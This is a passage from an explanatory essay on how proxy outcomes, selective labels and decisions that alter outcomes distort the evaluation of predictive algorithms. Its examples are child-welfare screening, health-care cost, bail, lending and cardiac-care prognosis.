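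Evidence about the measurement step has to come from elsewhere. Guerdan and colleagues borrow two standards from the social sciences. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it captures what it is meant to. A county that removed children from their homes under strict, unchanging rules would produce a reliable record, but the record would not be a valid measure of danger if many of those children were safe.

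The tools discussed below predate 2025, and some are simple statistical formulas. A more powerful model would have the same problem, because it would only predict the chosen proxy better. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* applies its framework to both classical models and generative AI.

### Health-care cost and re-arrest

Health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted health-care costs. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. This happened because Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them. Correcting the disparity would raise Black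 patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose two patients have the same illnesses. One sees a doctor whenever necessary and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A model that predicted both costs to the dollar would give the second patient lower priority, and checking it against cost records would reveal no error. If a doctor enrolled the second patient anyway, a researcher who scored decisions against cost would count the override as a mistake.

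Courts face a similar gap between reoffending and re-arrest. The gap does more damage when some offences are more likely than others to lead to an arrest, because this can change how defendants rank by risk. Suppose that 30% of the defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and a fifth in the other. The re-arrest rates are then 15% and 6%. A perfect model of re-arrest would rate the first group as two and a half times as risky as the second, although both reoffend equally often.

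Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, found that the chance of arrest for violent crime varies substantially between types of offence and between places. For assault and robbery, arrest was generally more likely when the offender was white, perhaps because police put fewer resources into the less serious violent crimes against Black victims. When the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of each crime, the strength and even the direction of the association with race depended on which crimes they included, so a court cannot fix a re-arrest score with one standard correction for race. The researchers also warn that such scores can severely underestimate reoffending in some groups, such as sex offenders.

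### Removal from home as a proxy for harm

Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016. A call worker takes a report, gathers the family's records, and runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor then decides whether the county will investigate. The first version combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. In 2018, after noticing problems themselves with the model that predicted new reports, the developers dropped it and kept the one that predicted foster care.

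A record of removals misses children who are in danger but do not need removal, and it includes some children whom nobody abused. One call worker described teenagers in conflict with their parents who tell the police that they don't feel safe at home, and a court then has to place them somewhere. A worker also pointed out that only the county can remove a child, so the county's own involvement raises the chance of removal.

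These accounts come from Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, and Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The two papers draw on the same visits to the county in July 2021, so they aren't independent evidence. The team interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors and watched most of them at work. The team observed 32 calls, but only seven led to a recommendation that used the tool, so the findings rest largely on the interviews and on 14 decisions by supervisors.

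Five call workers and two supervisors told the team that a new report did not necessarily mean a child was at risk. Four call workers and one supervisor objected to using foster care as a proxy. In practice, workers asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds, and whether a parent was using drugs. These questions mostly concern safety in the next few days or weeks.

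The developers had chosen a two-year window to add a longer view to the workers' focus on immediate danger. Some workers accepted this idea but did not know how to combine a two-year risk with their own assessment. Others thought long-term risk was the wrong basis for deciding whether to investigate a call. In 2018 a deputy director had attributed the workers' focus on the immediate allegation partly to their still learning to trust the score. Kawakami and colleagues found that the disagreement went beyond trust, since a worker could believe the tool predicted removal accurately and still find the prediction unhelpful.

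### What screeners knew about the score

The county told workers little about how the tool worked because it feared that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers tried to figure it out by betting on what a score would be and by running the tool with and without a particular relative. They correctly inferred that earlier reports tended to raise the score. They also believed that adding people to a report raised it, but this was true only of parents and alleged perpetrators, and adding children lowered it. Workers learned to predict the score this way, but they could not learn how closely it tracked harm, because they were comparing their guesses with the score and not with what happened to the child.

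*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found similar confusion in a Colorado county that was introducing a tool to predict the same two-year outcome. Nineteen screeners in three teams worked through real past referrals while seeing the score. One team reported not knowing enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

Zytek and colleagues recorded this as a confusing prediction target. They ruled out the possibility that the target was also unhelpful, because the developers had built the model to provide relevant information. That reason describes what the developers intended, but the dispute is about whether they succeeded. Rhema Vaithianathan, a co-author of the study, had helped build the tools in both counties.

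The team then designed displays to explain the scores and tested them with 13 screeners. The screeners rated a list of the factors behind each score as helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses. They rated another display, which included how often the county had removed children with a given score, as helpful in 20.5%. A list of factors can help a screener see why the model predicts a removal, but the screener still has to judge whether a removal would indicate danger.

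### Disputes over predictions, targets and goals

In one Allegheny case, the score seemed high mainly because the report included the child's father. The call worker knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. The worker therefore had reason to think removal was less likely than the score implied, so this was a dispute over the prediction. The county could test such reasoning by checking how often it removed children in similar cases.

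In another example, a supervisor said that truant teenagers received high scores even though missing school did not put a 15- or 16-year-old in danger. If teenagers often enter foster care because of family conflict, the score could accurately predict removal even if the supervisor is right about the danger. Removal records cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the score should predict removal or danger.

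The same complaint can be about a tool's target or its accuracy, depending on what the tool predicts. Workers often discounted high scores for separated parents who kept reporting each other out of spite. Such parents probably will report each other again, so a high score from the original model, which predicted new reports, could be accurate. The workers were objecting to its target. The later version predicts only foster care placement. A worker who makes the same complaint about that version may be disputing its accuracy, because past reports of this kind may raise the score more than they raise the chance of placement.

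People may also agree about the risk and the target but disagree about the decision, because the score omits something they care about, such as a family's interest in not being investigated. Zytek and colleagues note that a needless investigation can cause lasting distress for parents and children and damage parents' careers and finances. Such investigations are common. In 2018, American agencies investigated 56% of referrals and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those. Chouldechova (2020), in *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, cites an estimate that 37.4% of American children experience an investigation by the age of 18.

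A little arithmetic shows how an omitted goal changes the decision. Let *p* be the chance that a child is being harmed, *B* the benefit of investigating when that is true, and *C* the cost that any investigation imposes on the family. Investigating is worthwhile when:

p × B > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ B

Someone who thinks the benefit is ten times the cost will investigate whenever the risk exceeds 10%, while someone who thinks it is four times the cost will wait until the risk exceeds 25%. At a risk of 20%, they will make opposite decisions, and a better estimate of the risk would not resolve their disagreement. Staff time also matters. One supervisor decided not to investigate a call with a score of 13, partly to avoid overloading the caseworkers.

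### The oracle test

In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2018) proposed a thought experiment that helps to separate these disputes. They asked which objections would remain if an oracle could predict the proxy with perfect accuracy. The objection about the father in jail would disappear, because an oracle would have taken his absence into account, but the objection about truant teenagers would remain.

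| Target outcome | Proxy | What would still be wrong with a perfect prediction of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical need | Health-care cost | Sick patients who cannot get care would still rank low |
| Reoffending | Re-arrest | Offences that lead to no arrest would still count as good behaviour, and the defendant's interest in liberty would be missing |
| Harm to a child | Removal within two years | Harmed children who stay at home would still score low, and the family's interest in avoiding an investigation would be missing |

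The test is useful before anyone has built a model because it requires no data, but it doesn't measure how large each problem is. Real models are far from perfect, and a problem that an oracle would remove may cause most of the mistakes in practice. A county could pass the oracle test by choosing an excellent proxy and still have a tool that predicts that proxy badly.

### Scoring people against the proxy

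A gap between proxy and target also distorts measures of reliance. Suppose workers override the tool's recommendation to investigate in 20 calls, and the county later removes the child from home in 12 of them. If removal is the measure, 12 of the 20 overrides (60%) were under-reliance. Suppose also that eight of the 12 removals followed family conflict without any abuse, and that one of the eight children who stayed at home came to harm. If harm is the measure, five of the 20 overrides (25%) were mistakes. Removal records would instead make the workers look better than they were if the children harmed at home outnumbered those removed without abuse.

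Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of workers using the Allegheny tool with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%.

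The result reversed after the county supplied corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reported 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for the workers. They concluded that they could not say which was more accurate, even on the outcomes the tool was built to predict. Even a stable result would have had limited meaning, because the workers were not trying to predict those outcomes.

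The finding about race still held after the correction. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Whether the smaller gap is an improvement depends on how many children in each group were in danger, which the county's records do not show.

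Records of how often workers agreed with the tool also need careful interpretation. Several workers felt pressure not to override it too often, and some admitted following a score against their own judgment. One call worker said the score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers then watched this worker switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. Anyone measuring reliance by how often workers followed the advice would have counted this case, whatever the worker believed about the child.

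Scoring against a proxy affects training too. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues point out in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) that measuring workers by the tool's target assumes they should learn to act like the tool. If the county gave workers feedback on removals, they might get better at predicting removals without getting better at recognising danger.

### Checking a score against other outcomes

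When no record captures the target, developers can train a model on one proxy and test its scores against others that experts consider relevant. For child protection, Guerdan and colleagues suggest confirmed allegations, new reports, acceptance for services, foster care and hospital visits. A score that predicts all of these is more likely to reflect something real about a child's situation than one that predicts only removal.

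The Allegheny tool has passed one check of this kind. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which children with higher scores on its second version were hospitalised for injuries at higher rates. This is better evidence than a link with new reports would be, because hospitals treat injuries regardless of what the county decides. But injuries cover only part of the target, since many neglected children never go to hospital with one. The cost algorithm failed a similar check when Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with signs of illness and found different levels of illness at the same score.

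Several outcomes can also share the same bias. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 children, and 100 children in each group suffer harm. The first group uses more public services, so professionals notice 60 of its harmed children and only 30 in the second. New reports, confirmed allegations and removals all depend on someone noticing, so all three would be about twice as common in the first group. A score that rated the first group as twice as risky would appear accurate on all three measures, even though the true risk was equal.

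In Allegheny County, six call workers and three supervisors suspected something like this. They thought the tool gave families with more involvement in public systems scores that were too high. The county partly addresses this concern in its documentation, reporting that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores than those of similar families without benefits. But families on benefits may also have more contact with public health services or the courts, and those records could raise their scores.

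Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a shared bias would have to be to change a conclusion. In the example, the true ratio of risk between the groups equals the recorded ratio of 2 divided by how many times as likely professionals are to notice harm in the first group as in the second. If they were twice as likely, the true ratio would be 1, meaning the groups had the same risk. If they were only 1.2 times as likely, the true ratio would be about 1.7, and most of the recorded difference would be real. To know which figure is correct, researchers would need separate evidence of how often professionals notice harm in each group.

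### Why an imperfect proxy may still be useful

Defenders of these tools can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that call workers also judge danger imperfectly, under time pressure and with more records than they can read. A score built on a flawed proxy may still rank children by danger better than a worker could alone. An ethical analysis written for Allegheny County, which Cheng and colleagues quote, described the tool as "more accurate than any alternative" and an ethical case against using the most accurate instrument as hard to imagine.

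Correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things move together, can show when the reply works. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.7 with removal, and removal has a correlation of 0.6 with harm. If the score is related to harm only through removal, its correlation with harm is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A worker whose unaided judgment has a correlation of 0.3 with harm would do worse than the score, even though the worker is trying to predict harm itself. Without that assumption, the score's correlation with harm could be close to zero, for example if the score mainly picks up reasons for removal that are unrelated to harm.

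Some evidence supports the defenders. Besides the link with injuries, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. Some Allegheny workers also valued the tool as a check on their own biases. One mentioned reports of a dirty house, where workers found it hard to separate risk to the child from their own moral judgment. The claim that the tool is more accurate than any alternative is harder to support, because the result of the comparison by Stapleton and colleagues reversed when the data changed.

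A mismatch between proxy and target does not by itself justify an override. The objection that removal from home is different from harm applies to every score the tool produces, so it gives a worker no reason to reject one score and accept another. The worker needs some sign that removal is a poor proxy for harm in the case at hand, such as a teenager who may enter foster care because of a quarrel at home. When Guerdan and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, they found no experiment that separated this kind of warranted scepticism from a general aversion to algorithms.

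The defenders compare the proxy with unaided judgment, but an organisation choosing a tool can also look for a better proxy, which a worker looking at a score cannot do. The cost algorithm might well have ranked patients more accurately than busy doctors could, but that would have been a poor reason to keep predicting cost when the health system also had records of illness.

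## When the decision hides or changes the outcome

A lender can choose a proxy more easily than a child-protection agency can, because loan default is close to what the lender cares about. But the lender sees defaults only among the applicants it approves. The underlying difficulty, as D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

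### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe this situation by giving each case one outcome for every decision that someone could make. For a loan applicant, let Y(1) be what the lender would record after approving the loan and Y(0) what it would record after refusing it, with 1 for a default and 0 for no default. These are the applicant's potential outcomes. If D is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the recorded outcome is:

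Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0)

The formula keeps the potential outcome that matches the decision and drops the other, which becomes the counterfactual outcome. This causes two separate problems.

Nobody can default on a loan they never received, so Y(0), the outcome if the loan is refused, is always 0. A refused applicant's record therefore doesn't show Y(1), the outcome if the loan is granted, which is what a credit score predicts. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects bail decisions, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date.

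In other settings, both potential outcomes can vary. A child may come to harm whether or not the county investigates, but an investigation may make harm less likely. The county can record an outcome for every child, but its decision helped produce that outcome. The difference between Y(1) and Y(0) is the effect of the intervention, and nobody can observe it for any individual child.

| Setting | If the decision-maker says yes | If the decision-maker says no | What the records lack |
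|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | The borrower repays or defaults | No default is possible | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Bail | The defendant appears in court or does not | The defendant cannot miss court | What detained defendants would have done |
| Child protection | An investigation may prevent harm | Harm may occur | What the other choice would have led to, for every child |
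| Intensive care after cardiac arrest | Treatment continues and the patient wakes or does not | The patient dies | Whether patients would have woken if treatment had continued |

### A lending example

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 600 default. An algorithm would also approve 600 people, but it would replace 100 of the lender's borrowers with 100 applicants whom the lender refused. Of the 100 borrowers it would drop, 20 defaulted. Let *p* be the unknown default rate among the 100 it would add. The number of defaults would then be:

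60 − 20 + 100p = 40 + 100p

The swap reduces defaults only if *p* is below 0.20. The lender's records establish the 40 defaults but leave *p* anywhere between 0 and 1, so the algorithm could produce between 40 and 140 defaults. Collecting more records of the same kind, even a million applications, would not help, because they would give a more precise default rate only for the borrowers the algorithm would drop and would not reveal the rate for the applicants it would add.

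The same gap affects measures of reliance. Suppose loan officers see the algorithm's advice before they decide.

| Advice | Officer's decision | Does the lender learn whether the applicant would repay? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approves | Yes |
| Approve | Refuses (override) | No |
| Refuse | Approves (override) | Yes |
| Refuse | Refuses | No |

The lender can tell whether an override was correct only when the officer approved someone the algorithm would have refused. Suppose officers override the advice 100 times, 50 times in each direction, and 35 of the 50 applicants they approved against advice repay. A report based on known outcomes would put the overrides at 70% correct. The true figure could be anywhere from 35%, if all 50 applicants they refused against advice would have repaid, to 85%, if all 50 would have defaulted. Officers also see outcomes only for the applicants they approved,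 which can mislead them about their refusals.

The lender could learn *p* by approving some of these applicants, for instance at random. Researchers who have only past records must rely on an assumption instead, and their methods differ mainly in what they assume.

### Filling in outcomes from similar cases

The crudest method is to ignore the refused applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how this can hide unfair treatment. Suppose a lender wants to know whether applicants who would repay are equally likely to be approved in two groups. If it looks only at approved applicants, the approval rate is 100% in both groups by definition, so the measured gap is zero however unfairly the lender treated the people it refused.

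Imputation fills in each missing outcome from similar cases with known outcomes. The lender finds approved borrowers with the same income and credit history as the 100 applicants the algorithm would add. If 12% of those borrowers defaulted, the lender sets *p* at 0.12 and expects 52 defaults after the swap instead of 60.

This assumes that applicants whom officers refused are no riskier than approved applicants with the same recorded data. The assumption fails if officers act on information that is not in the data. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from bail. Suppose some young defendants have gang tattoos, which strongly predict crime, and judges see the tattoos and never release anyone who has one. The data record age but not tattoos. Imputation would then give every young defendant the crime rate of those without tattoos,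 so an algorithm that released all of them would look much safer than it was.

Imputation also requires similar cases with known outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the data contain everything the experts knew. If every loan officer refuses applicants with a recent bankruptcy, the lender has no similar approved applicants to compare them with. A model will still produce an estimate for them, but only by extrapolating from applicants without a recent bankruptcy.

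The error from a poor imputation depends on what share of outcomes is missing. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated repayment rate equals the share of the group that was refused, multiplied by the average error for those people. Suppose a lender refuses 60% of one group and 20% of another, and its model overestimates repayment among refused applicants by ten percentage points in both. The estimates will be six points too high for the first group and two points too high for the second, so the comparison between the groups will be off by four points even though the model makes the same average error for refused applicants in each.

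### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the selective labels problem for machine learning and proposed a way to avoid filling in every missing outcome. Their idea was to use the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. The comparison has four steps:

1. Find decision-makers who receive similar cases but approve different shares of them.
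2. Take the cases that the lenient ones approved, all of which have known outcomes.
3. Have the algorithm reject the riskiest of these until its approval rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker.
4. Compare the outcomes of the cases that remain with those of the cases the stricter decision-maker approved.

Suppose the lender with 60 defaults among 600 loans is a strict officer. A lenient colleague receives 1,000 similar applicants and approves 800, of whom 120 default. The algorithm removes the 200 borrowers with the highest predicted risk from those 800, and 75 of the 200 had defaulted. That leaves 600 loans with 45 defaults, compared with the strict officer's 60, and every outcome in the comparison is known.

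Kleinberg and colleagues applied this method to bail in New York City, where state law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. The data covered 758,027 defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and received a release decision from a judge. The researchers set aside about 200,000 cases for a final check, trained a model on 443,751 of the rest and tested it on the other 110,938. The model, a collection of decision trees, used each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

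Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. The researchers therefore compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, where defendants' characteristics did not appear to vary with the judge's leniency. They divided the judges into five equal groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next released 6.6 percentage points fewer.

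Jailing those extra people reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. By choosing whom to jail from among the people the most lenient judges released, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction with a 2.8 percentage point increase in the jailing rate, or a 20.1% reduction with the full 6.6 point increase. The second group's extra detainees could all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. Across all the stricter groups, the algorithm needed on average 48.2% of the extra jailing to match the judges' reductions in missed court dates.

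One weakness of this comparison is that the algorithm starts with people whom lenient judges chose to release, so it benefits from any special skill those judges have at assessing defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges, then using it to predict the behaviour of defendants released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at judging risk, their defendants would have behaved better than similar-looking defendants released by others, and the model would have underestimated the risk.

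The method also says nothing about the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, including whom to release from jail, the researchers had to return to imputation. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), the published version, reports that this policy could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. ("Crime" in the New York results means failure to appear.)

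They then checked how far these gains depended on the imputed outcomes, by assuming that every defendant whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. For example, among 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 20%, judges overall might release 70 and the most lenient judges 85. Of the 30 in jail, the most lenient judges would have released 15, who keep the predicted risk of 20%. The other 15 count as certain to miss court, so the assumed risk among the 30 rises from 20% to 60%. Under this assumption, missed court dates would still fall by about 14%, or jailing by about 19%. These are 58.3% and 44.2% of the original reductions. Much of the gain remained because it came from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, so their outcomes were known.

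These results are strong evidence that the judges ranked defendants poorly by their risk of missing court. They are weaker evidence about the effect of giving judges algorithmic advice, because the simulation assumes that judges would always follow the algorithm. The judges had also seen recommendations from a six-item checklist, so the study compared the algorithm with judges who already had some help. The model and the data are now old, so the size of the gain could be different today.

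Later papers have built on this approach. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed methods for measuring whether overrides add useful private information or bring back human mistakes, even when some outcomes are missing. A more recent paper by Ashesh Rambachan, quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The estimate is a minimum because methods that allow for private information often give a minimum or a range instead of a single figure.

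### Bounds when people act on unrecorded information

Researchers can also accept that refused applicants may differ from approved ones and ask how large the difference would have to be to change the conclusion. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, set upper and lower limits on how much the two groups' risks differ among people with the same recorded data, and calculate every result consistent with those limits.

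In the lending example, similar approved borrowers defaulted 12% of the time. The conclusion depends on how much riskier the refused applicants could be:

| Assumption about the refused applicants | Possible values of p | Defaults after the swap | Does the swap beat 60 defaults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk as similar borrowers | 12% | 52 | Yes |
| Up to 5 points riskier | 12% to 17% | 52 to 57 | Yes |
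| Up to 10 points riskier | 12% to 22% | 52 to 62 | Unclear |
| No assumption | 0% to 100% | 40 to 140 | Unclear |

The conclusion stops being certain at a gap of eight points, which Rambachan and colleagues would call the breakdown level. People who know the lender's business can then discuss whether officers are good enough at spotting hidden risks for the gap to be that large. Other data can help set the limits. For example, some refused applicants have other debts, and whether they default on those gives some indication of how they would have handled the loan.

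The researchers applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded information, the credit score they examined appeared more accurate for higher-income applicants. They worked out how much unrecorded information would make that difference disappear. Applicants can also turn down the bank's offer, so even a complete account of how officers decide would not explain all the missing outcomes.

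Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, found a case in which no limits on the missing outcomes are necessary. They compare the algorithm in use with possible replacements, assuming the current algorithm was right wherever the outcome is missing. If a replacement still makes fewer errors, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

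Suppose the current algorithm is wrong about 90 of 600 applicants with known outcomes, and a replacement is wrong about 50 of them. The two disagree about 30 of the 400 applicants whose outcomes are missing. Even if the current algorithm is right about all 30, the replacement still makes 10 fewer errors overall. If they disagreed about 60, the replacement could make 20 more errors overall, so we couldn't tell from the records which algorithm is more accurate.

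Liu and colleagues require the replacement to improve accuracy for each of two groups, such as two racial groups, without widening the gap in how often the groups receive a favourable decision. Their method constructs such a replacement whenever one exists. The guarantee covers only these measures of error and fairness, and it requires some known outcomes of both kinds for every type of applicant. If officers refused everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender would again have no comparable cases.

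### Patients whom nobody tested

Medical researchers have for decades studied a version of selective labels, which they call verification bias. Doctors give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients they suspect of having a disease, so a study that includes only those patients can misjudge how well a cheaper test or a model would work on everyone else.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that the error can be large enough to reverse a model's ranking of patients. They studied how models predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the diagnosis requires catheterization, an invasive procedure. Some forms of the disease show clearly on an ECG, but others can occur with a normal one.

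Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 100 of them have a form of the disease that an ECG can't detect. Doctors notice other signs, such as severe pain, and test 80 of these 100 patients. They also test 45 of the 900 healthy ones, so 80 of the 125 tested patients (64%) are ill. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs. Of these, 40% are ill, and doctors test 90% of them regardless of other signs, so about 40% of the tested patients are ill. A model trained on the tested patients from both groups would therefore predict a higher risk of disease for patients with normal ECGs. But among untested patients, only about 2% of those with normal ECGs (20 of 875) are ill, compared with about 40% of those with abnormal ECGs, so the model would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

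The researchers found this pattern in data from an American emergency department. They trained three recent ECG models to predict which catheterized patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery, and the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, the AUCs for predicting a major heart problem or death within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing. This untested group had 65,854 visits, compared with 2,437 in the catheterized group.

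A second experiment used models trained on catheterized patients in Chongqing, China. Those trained to recognise three kinds of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested American patients. A model trained to recognise unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Serious events occurred in 34.3% of the tenth of patients with its lowest scores and 5.7% of the tenth with its highest.

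The two American results use different outcomes because nobody knows which untested patients needed a stent, so some of the reversal may have other causes. For example, doctors may avoid catheterizing very frail patients, and a model that has learned to predict who receives a stent could give those patients low scores even though many of them soon die. The heart-attack models show that ECGs contain useful information about untested patients, but they don't rule out this explanation. Either way, a hospital could not have used the models' good results among tested patients to judge how well they would perform in the much larger untested group.

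### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In the cases discussed so far, missing outcomes were left blank in the record. When a decision changes the outcome, the record shows the changed outcome, which an evaluator can easily mistake for the one they need.

Suppose a hospital model warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 50 of them would do so without extra care. Doctors act on every warning, and their treatment prevents 40 of those deteriorations. The records show 100 warnings and ten deteriorations, so the model appears to be right only 10% of the time. In another hospital with identical patients, doctors ignore the warnings and 50 patients deteriorate, so the same model appears to be right half the time, even though its warnings helped no one.

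Reliance scores go wrong in the same way. In the first hospital, an evaluator who compares warnings with recorded outcomes would count 90 cases of over-reliance, although in 40 of them the doctor's response to the warning saved the patient. If a doctor ignored a correct warning, the patient's recorded outcome would show that the warning was correct.

A rise or fall in bad outcomes among flagged patients therefore does not clearly show whether a model is better or worse. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* argues that evaluators should treat a prediction system as a change of policy and measure its effect on decisions and outcomes. It cites a study suggesting that a Wisconsin system that warns schools about pupils at risk of dropping out had little or no effect on those pupils' success. Counting the flagged pupils who later graduated would not have measured that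 effect, because a pupil who graduates after a warning may have received useful help or may never have needed it.

Bail largely avoids this problem, which is one reason Kleinberg and colleagues chose it. They had to estimate what defendants would do if released, but they already knew that jailing defendants would keep them from missing court. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient has to estimate what would happen both with and without treatment.

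### Predictions that make themselves true

When a warning leads to effective help, the predicted harm is prevented and a correct prediction looks wrong. Doctors who stop treatment because of a pessimistic prognosis can also cause the outcome it predicted, so the prognosis looks accurate even if the patient would have recovered with treatment.

Many patients remain in a coma after their hearts have stopped and restarted, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it because they expect no recovery, the patient dies. As in lending, the decision prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. But while a refused applicant has no repayment record, the patient's death is recorded and appears to confirm the prognosis.

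Ordinary accuracy measures can improve when this happens. Suppose a model gives 100 patients low scores and another 100 high scores. With continued treatment, 20 patients in the low group and 60 in the high group would recover, and the model's AUC would be about 0.71, counting ties as half. Now suppose doctors follow the model and withdraw treatment from everyone in the low group. The 20 who would have recovered die, while 60 in the high group still recover. Those 20 deaths raise the AUC to about 0.86.

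*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients at one American medical centre. Hospital records showed whether the brain had recovered in 1,068 of them, of whom 726 had done well. The other 1,429 had uncertain outcomes. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support. For the other 562, organ failure or another cardiac arrest prevented anyone from seeing whether the brain would recover.

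Developers have often labelled all such deaths as failures to recover. A model trained on those labels largely predicts when doctors will stop treatment. Leaving these patients out could make predictions too optimistic, because 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, and those with uncertain outcomes were on average much sicker. About two thirds of the uncertain group had the most severe category of coma, compared with 9% of those who recovered.

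Shen and colleagues used expert estimates from an earlier clinical study as a third source of information. Three to five experts read a summary of each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to leave hospital if life support had continued. They chose from seven categories, which ran from no chance to more than 50%. Most answers were in the two lowest categories, meaning a chance of 1% or less.

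For patients with known outcomes, the researchers compared models using the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (lower is better). For patients with uncertain outcomes, they used the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average estimate.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain outcomes |
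|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderately adjusted towards the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strongly adjusted towards the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The three models have almost identical AUCs, but they would give families of the uncertain patients very different estimates. AUC doesn't measure this difference because it depends only on how a model ranks patients, yet a decision about life support may depend on whether the chance of recovery is 1% or 40%. The strongly adjusted model agrees closely with the experts but does badly on known outcomes, where its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 produced by giving every patient a 50% chance.

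Labels based on the experts' estimates can also be disputed. For some patients, the experts disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was above or below 1%, a threshold that matters in decisions about life support. Estimates of 0.5% and 3% are close by most standards, but they fall on opposite sides of that threshold. A later biopsy may show who was right about a disputed X-ray, but no later test can show whether a patient who has died would have woken.

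The experts could also share a mistake, because they learned what to expect partly from patients like these. If doctors usually withdraw treatment when they see certain signs, few experts will have seen what happens when treatment continues, and their agreement may reflect the same practice that produced the deaths. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe, and do not claim that a model closer to the estimates is more accurate. Hospitals may find the estimates most useful for identifying patients about whom experts disagree, since a confident prediction deserves particular suspicion in those cases.

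### Retraining on records the model has shaped

Developers often update models with recent data. When earlier predictions have influenced those data, updating can make the errors worse.

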